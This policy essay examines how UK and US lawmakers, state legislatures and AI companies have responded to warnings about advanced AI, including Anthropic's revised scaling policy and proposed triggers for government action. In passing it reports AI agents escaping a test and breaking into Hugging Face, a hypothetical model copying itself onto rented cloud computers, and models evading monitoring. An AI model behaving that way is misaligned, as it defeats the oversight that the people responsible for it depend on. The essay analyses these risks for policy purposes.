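García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026, ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings and had more than 100 supporters. By 5 May it had 125, or about 9% of all UK parliamentarians, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. The two belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this as a conflict of interest. They report that 48.5% of politicians signed after a meeting. If they counted the same way as García Martínez, later meetings must have gone much better than the early ones.

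García Martínez reports that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters. They introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. Fear of looking foolish may have held some of them back until then. But AI was also in the news more by that time, and ControlAI had a year of practice, which could also have made recruiting easier.

In August 2026, ControlAI's campaign website, *Superintelligent AI*, put the number of lawmakers it had briefed in the UK, the US, Canada and Germany at more than 400. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gave the March total as 279, plus more than 90 US congressional offices. The website also listed more than 30 supporters in Canada, where ControlAI's work had led to parliamentary hearings, and "125+" in the UK. The UK figure had hardly changed since May, perhaps because ControlAI had already reached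 most of those willing to support it, or because it had started asking for something stronger.

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, which adds that such private members' bills very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. The bill's next debate was due on 13 November.

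These briefings led to more than a request for another briefing, but not to a law. The government answered Sobel with a refusal, which supporters of the bill can contest. Its handling of binding regulation looks more like deferral. Labour promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, and nearly two years later ControlAI's supporters were still asking for them.

ControlAI may also have been briefing people with too little power. lgonza compares its campaign with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. The Big Ask succeeded when the government adopted the idea and introduced the bill itself. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers and had about one documented meeting with a minister between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others in ministers' meetings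 on the subject by almost nine to one.

### Congress in the spring and summer of 2026

Members of the US Congress also heard a great deal about AI in 2026, but were usually not asked to do anything specific. On 16 April a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, describes members raising a series of worries, including AI's energy use, fake pornographic images and the risk that civil servants might paste sensitive data into chatbots. The Republican Eli Crane asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction".

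Spencer Overton, a law professor, told the members that their constituents were "looking for you, not for companies" to protect them. This made it very clear who was responsible, but Overton was speaking to everyone in the room and gave no one a particular task. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that the danger was real but had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits. Frost sounded less like a free-rider than like the players in the threshold games who did not trust the rest of their group to pay.

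That month OpenAI and Anthropic also gave classified briefings to the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee about AI models that are good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* reports that at a separate briefing, members saw how AI models with disabled safeguards could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterward, Republican Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". Republican August Pfluger found the demonstration "very scary" and said that Congress and the executive branch needed to work with industry, which doesn't make any one of the three responsible for acting first.

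A bill in July was more specific. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted to let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models the government considers too dangerous. Companies would have to build the means to do so and report incidents. The bill appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors had probably started drafting the bill before then, so the incident may have done more to draw attention to it than to prompt it.

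In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a House Democratic panel that was considering which AI policies to take up in 2027 if the party won the November elections.

### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. The House had four working days left before the elections.

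Congress passed none of these proposals in that time. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what to do. By 28 September, the only action that still looked possible before the elections was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

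Members who accepted that something had to be done put it off in three ways:

| Left to | Example | What would make it a plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next Congress | Joe Morelle, a House Democrat, wanted AI to be a top priority "in the next Congress" | A written bill and a date for a vote |
| Further briefings | Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators | A question that the briefing would settle |
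| A select committee | A senior House Democrat thought it could "do that work for me" | Power to send bills to a vote, and a deadline |

The Democrats who spoke of 2027 had a good excuse, because Republicans controlled both chambers and Democrats could not schedule a vote. The next Congress would meet on 3 January, less than four months later, which is a short wait if the danger is several years away. But a bill that has not passed by then lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it, whereas unfinished business at the climate summits carries over automatically.

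Schumer's demand covered tests of advanced AI, China's access to chips and the threat of cyberattacks. Committee staff had received classified briefings on some of these topics in April, but most senators had not. AFP's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Schumer also said Congress must act if President Trump did not. He gave no deadline, so nobody can tell when Trump will have failed to act.

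In September, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, which is a temporary committee for a single subject. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. The senior Democrat who liked the idea said anonymously that it "would be a waste" for staff to learn a lot about AI if another panel could do so. This is a clear example of leaving work to somebody else, but the lawmaker also said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and so had not accepted the warning. The lawmaker did agree that Congress needed to understand AI better, so the response was partly disbelief in the extreme danger and partly deferral on the rest.

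These are remarks that journalists chose to print, from a few of the 535 members of Congress. They are good evidence that each kind of deferral occurs, but not of how common it is.

### The case against acting at once

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, argued that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he said would threaten every American. He wanted lawmakers to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies and avoid smothering innovation.

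Members who describe Congress as light years behind are poorly placed to write good rules in four days. Those rules would bind American companies but not Chinese ones, so if the danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful AI, strict American rules might only change who builds it. A country that holds back alone is much like a player who buys the expensive chips while the others keep their money.

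However, the argument works much better against some proposals than others. A pause could end American companies' lead, but having to report incidents would hardly slow them down. The race with China can also be a reason to act. At the April roundtable, the former Pentagon official Mark Beall warned that the United States could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with certain national security concerns.

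Johnson refused only emergency rules. For the longer term, he proposed that Congress sit down with the heads of AI companies, and Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that he favoured a "partnership" with them. The proposal had no date and no question to settle, so it was close to putting off a decision until further briefings. Trump refused more plainly, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

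Other people doubted the prediction itself. The anonymous Democrat said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. At the roundtable, Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone but still wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. His position is reasoned and cannot fairly count as deferral, because he supported a measure that would be useful whether or not the extreme claim was true. Coxon's warning gave doubters little to check, since it contained a date but no measured trend. ControlAI's experience suggests that strong language does not put every politician off, though its signatories had also had 45 minutes to ask questions.

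### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. From January they will decide which bills get a vote and can compel witnesses to testify. Mesa (2026) reports in *Democrats' AI Dilemma* that the party drew on scepticism about AI in its campaign. Republican leaders' open refusal had given it something to campaign against, but nobody can say how many votes this changed.

On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and said the next leader should have a plan for regulation on the first day. He wanted the plan to support independent testing of AI models, and asked the party to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He also suggested a select committee.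 The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails quickly.

There is a good case for such a committee. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility for it is spread over many committees that rarely move together. Gallego's plan, described in The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026), is for a single Senate committee to speed up legislation. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, prefers one committee for both chambers, as described in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026).

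Whether the AI committee would speed anything up depends on its powers. In 2007 House Democrats created a select committee on global warming that could hold hearings but not write legislation. An existing committee wrote the climate bill that passed the House in 2009 and died in the Senate. Hickenlooper wanted the AI committee to "complement" the existing ones, but did not say whether it could send bills to a vote. In September, some House members had already objected that a new panel might clash with existing committees. Members also have ambitions within those committees, and the day after the election Zoe Lofgren announced a bid to chair one of them, House Science (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026).

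In late November, much of lawmakers' attention went to Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. They wanted to know whether it had complied with export controls and what part the government had played in reinstating its chief executive, Jensen Huang. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations that lawmakers say they will pursue, and all four entries for 23 November concern Nvidia. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on 3 December. Congress can evidently move within weeks when there is a named person to question and a committee with a clear claim to the subject, though a hearing is much easier to arrange than a law is to pass, and a scandal offers more political reward.

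By early December, members had formed a bipartisan caucus on AI, but bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders thought his colleagues were beginning to wake up but wondered whether they would do so fast enough. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes Democrats turning their attention to the larger dangers.

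The new majority removes one reason for waiting but leaves others. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both chambers, including at least 11 Republican senators. A Democrat who said in September that the party would deal with AI in 2027 was therefore making a promise that depends on Republican votes.

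### The states that legislated

Without waiting for Congress, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws between September 2025 and July 2026 that require developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators in those states had heard much the same warnings as members of Congress, about the same trend and with the same uncertainty about where the danger begins. These laws are evidence against any strong claim that such warnings make lawmakers defer.

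In all three states, one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, so its members could not wait for a better majority or blame the other side. There are also 50 states, and if each independently had only a 5% chance of passing such a law, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would pass it. A few states can therefore act even if most legislatures defer, whereas a federal law needs the House, the Senate and usually the president to agree.

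California also provides an example of deferral to another body that ended in a law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. The group published its report in June 2025, and that September Newsom signed a narrower, less strict law that drew on the report.

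## Who must act when an AI threshold is crossed

Arrangements for dealing with dangerous AI models include the new state laws, AI companies' own safety policies, the EU's rules for the most capable models, the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October 2026, and a US-China channel for discussing AI incidents. To work as a trigger, an arrangement must specify what to measure, what level requires action, who must act, what they must do and by when, and who checks.

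| Arrangement | What is measured | Level | Who must act | What they must do, and by when | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | The pace of its AI progress, among other things | Two years' progress in one year | Anthropic | Improve security, monitoring and testing, with no fixed date | An outside reviewer, in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation, revenue, incidents | 10^26 operations and $500 million a year; companies set their own danger levels | The developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's attorney general |
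| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Revenue, incidents | $500 million a year | The developer | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office and the attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | Developer size, incidents | Large developers of the most advanced models | The developer | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
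| EU AI Act | Training computation | 10^25 operations | The provider | Notify the Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce risks | The European Commission |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | Unclear | Its head, Jay Clayton | Unclear | Unclear |
| US–China channel | AI incidents | Unclear | Both governments | Unclear | Unclear |

California uses two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue, to decide which companies have the heaviest duties. These are not levels of danger, which each large developer sets for itself in a framework that it must publish and follow. The developer can change the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, which is a mild duty to reply. Breaking its own rules can cost it up to $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company of that size.

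California's law does not specify what the state must do when it receives an incident report, apart from publishing an anonymised summary every year. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and it can require them to restrict a model or take it off the EU market. But the Commission does not have to use these powers, whatever level a measurement reaches.

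It is unclear what would oblige anyone in the last two rows to act. Congress can at least question Clayton, the director of national intelligence, about the Super Intelligence Force. The US–China channel could be useful in a crisis, but a channel alone does not make either side answer. China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon. By contrast, a 1988 agreement required Washington and Moscow to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, through centres they had set up for such messages. A similar agreement on AI would have to define an incident and set a deadline for reporting it.

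### Anthropic's promise to pause

The company policies came before the laws. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. These policies consist largely of if-then commitments, promises to take stated measures if a model shows a stated capability. Anthropic's original policy even promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

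At least one of the commitments led to action. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, even though the company was not certain that its models had reached the level that required them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models were available. Anthropic added that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards. For example, it cited a RAND report that describes protection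 against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a rival's carelessness is a good excuse for building a dangerous model depends partly on how the risks are related. Suppose that building a certain kind of model carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each company's model could go wrong for separate reasons, a second company raises the total risk from 10% to 19%. If all such models are safe or all are catastrophic, the second company adds no risk, and holding back would save nobody. Anthropic's argument works best in the second case, or if its own models are much safer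 than its rivals'.

Anthropic's new policy still commits it to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a clear lead in highly capable models but cannot yet make a strong argument that they are safe. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have made that argument for theirs, it will delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies in the case the company was worried about, a close race with even one careless competitor.

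The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the policy change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him up because he expected to want to be untied later, so the image fits the critics' case rather well. But a promise that its maker expects to break doesn't offer much protection, and Anthropic announced the change before it reached the levels concerned.

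### A threshold met in November 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic reported that it had met one of the thresholds in its new policy, which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when one year brings as much progress as the company would normally see in two, and AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the difference. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the announcement in a 10 November filing for Anthropic's planned share sale. The company based its judgement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

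Judging by expectations makes sense if the response takes time to prepare, because test results show a faster pace only after the research behind it has happened. It also makes the judgement hard to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calculated from Anthropic's unpublished figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 by mid-July. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public unable to judge whether the threshold was crossed.

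For a company at this threshold, the policy lists ambitious security research, a central log of all critical AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, and better attempts to break its own safeguards. It sets no deadlines for them. The filing said that Anthropic was "evaluating the implications".

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's published list did not include this step, but Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it considered this appropriate. The decision is evidence that a company can act on a trend without an outside order. However, the threshold is about what AI does inside the company, and a pause in releases does not stop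 Anthropic from using its newest models for research.

Inside Anthropic, at least, it is clear who decides. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. The board and a separate oversight trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what competitors are doing. When a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer, who can criticise the decision but not stop it, must receive a nearly complete version, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

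### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's reply

The companies have also begun to discuss shared limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Developers would commit not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A blog post by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

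How much time that leaves depends almost entirely on how fast the loss falls. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR researchers found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the exchange between the two companies, puts the loss of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, at about 0.876. Reaching 0.70 from there would take eight years at the old rate and less than 14 months at the new one. A safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place would be ready with years to spare at the old rate, but at the new rate it is already too late, even if OpenAI had made no progress since GPT-4.5.

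Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own loss figures and explained why loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks such as writing code. By oaoage's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability. Developers can also change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it. And a limit on loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

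Outside critics had similar worries. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so the raw figures can't be compared without an adjustment. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would be better than nothing but weaker than other ways to slow development. They argue that somebody could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that it would look weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text badly.

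Anthropic would track several measures of overall ability, of how well models can evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than a single number. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. As oaoage summarises it, the proposal would bind only Anthropic, and only to measuring and sharing. It sets no level at which anyone would have to slow down. Pachocki's proposal is closer to a trigger because it includes a required action, stopping, but it is also voluntary and leaves the companies to agree on the first limit.

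A firmer proposal may come in January 2027, when Anthropic intends to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

### Uncertain thresholds among AI companies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI companies disagree about where the dangerous levels lie and do not know how the others would respond if one were crossed, so each does less than it would if it could count on the rest. The paper compares this to the climate threshold games, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much they needed to contribute.

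Groups in the threshold games coped fairly well with not knowing how large the loss would be, contrary to Mengesha's claim that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of a threshold are uncertain. The collapse was also only partly due to uncertainty about what others would do, which is the paper's explanation. When the range of possible thresholds was wide, an expensive chip was a bad purchase even for a player who knew exactly what everyone else had planned.

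This matters for the paper's remedy, a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans for each scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. Reading one another's plans could reassure distrustful companies but would do little about free-riders. The players' generous pledges in the games are also a reason not to rely on announced plans.

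Mengesha's proposed incentives include a bond that companies lose if they do not act as promised. This is the stronger part of the proposal. In the chip game with the widest range, buying an expensive chip left a player €0.80 worse off, so a penalty of slightly more than that for each missing chip would have made buying it the better choice. A company's bond would likewise have to exceed what the company gains by breaking its promise, which could be billions of dollars for a company in the lead.

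Two differences between the games and AI also suggest that the games make the problem look easier than it is. Emission cuts add up, so one country can make up for another's failure. AI companies can't make up for each other in this way, because a single company could build the dangerous system. If four companies each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, all four would do so only 66% of the time. The reward for not cooperating also differs. In the games, a player who bought no chips saved a few euros, whereas a company that races ahead in AI may win the market.

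But there are only a few leading AI companies, and they can watch one another more easily than nearly 200 countries can. A known threshold would also be even more useful to them than to climate negotiators, because a company that was certain a training run would cause a catastrophe would have every reason to cancel it, whatever its rivals were doing. If the company were uncertain, it might take the risk because the potential reward is large.

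Anthropic's account of its policy change is some evidence for Mengesha's view. The company wrote that its uncertainty about the thresholds had produced only a weak case for joint action across the industry. Despite the same uncertainty, it added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025, when it could do so alone and at reasonable cost. Similarly, many players in the games bought the cheap chips even when they gave up on the expensive ones. But Anthropic had an interest in blaming circumstances for dropping a promise it no longer wanted to keep, so its explanation should not count for too much.

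### Deciding who acts for the state

Companies' thresholds also don't specify what a government should do when one is crossed. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that states should decide in advance who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. Its example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether any law lets it order the cloud company to shut the model down.

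Governments often plan by ranking dangers according to likelihood and harm. Britain's main risk assessment leaves out new risks that are more than two years away, or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. Mengesha and colleagues instead collect varied scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each scenario, they ask whether a given government capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do.

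In their pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and to act with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. If that result holds, a government could start building both before anyone agrees on how dangerous AI is, so disagreement about thresholds would be less of an obstacle. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under it, mobilising institutions was useful in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32%.

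Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot, with no substitute for any of them, so forgetting a single legal power could spoil an otherwise good plan. If a government had an independent 95% chance of having each capability ready, it would have all 12 ready only 54% of the time.

Mengesha and colleagues stress that these results are illustrative. They did the ratings themselves, covering only 13 of 65 capabilities and rating each at most twice. They also have not tested whether governments that plan this way respond better. A list of missing capabilities achieves little without deadlines and money, as was the case with the lessons of Britain's flu exercise.

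Their main claim is still persuasive because it does not depend on the ratings. In the 2019 American flu exercise, the lead department discovered that it could not assign tasks to the others. It is better to discover such a gap while planning than during an emergency, because legislatures rarely grant new powers within days. The two papers also complement each other. A government could use companies' filed plans to see where it needs powers of its own, then use those powers to check whether the companies keep their promises.

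### A worked design

California is a plausible place to start assigning responsibility for the risk that AI speeds up a company's research so much that people can no longer oversee it. Several leading developers have their headquarters there, and SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. The legislature would have to give the office new powers and a budget, perhaps funded by a fee on the companies.

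The indicator would be Anthropic's measure of pace, meaning how many years of ordinary progress a company makes in one year. Outside evaluators with full access to the data would calculate it every quarter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes useful cross-checks, such as how much of the research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'.

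Suppose the state decides that a pace of eight is too fast for meaningful human oversight. This is a policy choice, since nobody knows of a natural threshold there. Suppose also that proper logging, monitoring and inspection take 18 months to set up, and that the indicator lags six months behind events. AP (2026) reports an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace continued to double every year, the trigger level would be

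8 × 2^(−24/12) = 2

If it doubled every six months, the answer would be 0.5. That is slower than ordinary progress, so the state would already be too late to have oversight ready by eight. The state would need a faster measure, such as an immediate limit on computing power.

| Pace | Who must act | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | The company | Admit state inspectors within 30 days and start building the logs |
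| 2 | The director of the Office of Emergency Services | Within 30 days, order the company not to increase the computing power it uses to make its models more capable |
| 2, if the director issues no order | The same director | By the same deadline, publish the reasons, the evidence that would change the decision, and the time left before the pace reaches eight |

The order would end when inspectors confirmed that the logging and monitoring worked. At a yearly doubling, the lower level would give the company about five months' notice. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) drafts a definition of the work such an order should cover. The definition would include doubtful cases, exclude work that needs little computation, and leave companies free to spend the rest of their computing power on safety research.

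Under this rule, Anthropic's announcement of 10 November would have required an order or a public explanation by 10 December. An order would not have stopped the company's research or affected competitors outside California's jurisdiction, but everyone would have known who was responsible for responding.

The strongest objection to the design is that it would penalize companies for candour. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold when doing so committed it to little. If the same announcement had frozen part of its computing budget, its lawyers could have advised it to wait for results from current models and to point out that 1.97 is less than 2. Binding WHO advice would create the same problem for countries with an outbreak to report.

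Outside evaluators would help, but they would depend on the company's data and on judgements that experts dispute even with full access. The measurements may also become less reliable just when they are most needed. METR's researchers warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The state could reduce the temptation to hide a crossing by requiring only inspections at a pace of two, but then no limit on computing power would be in place while the pace kept rising.
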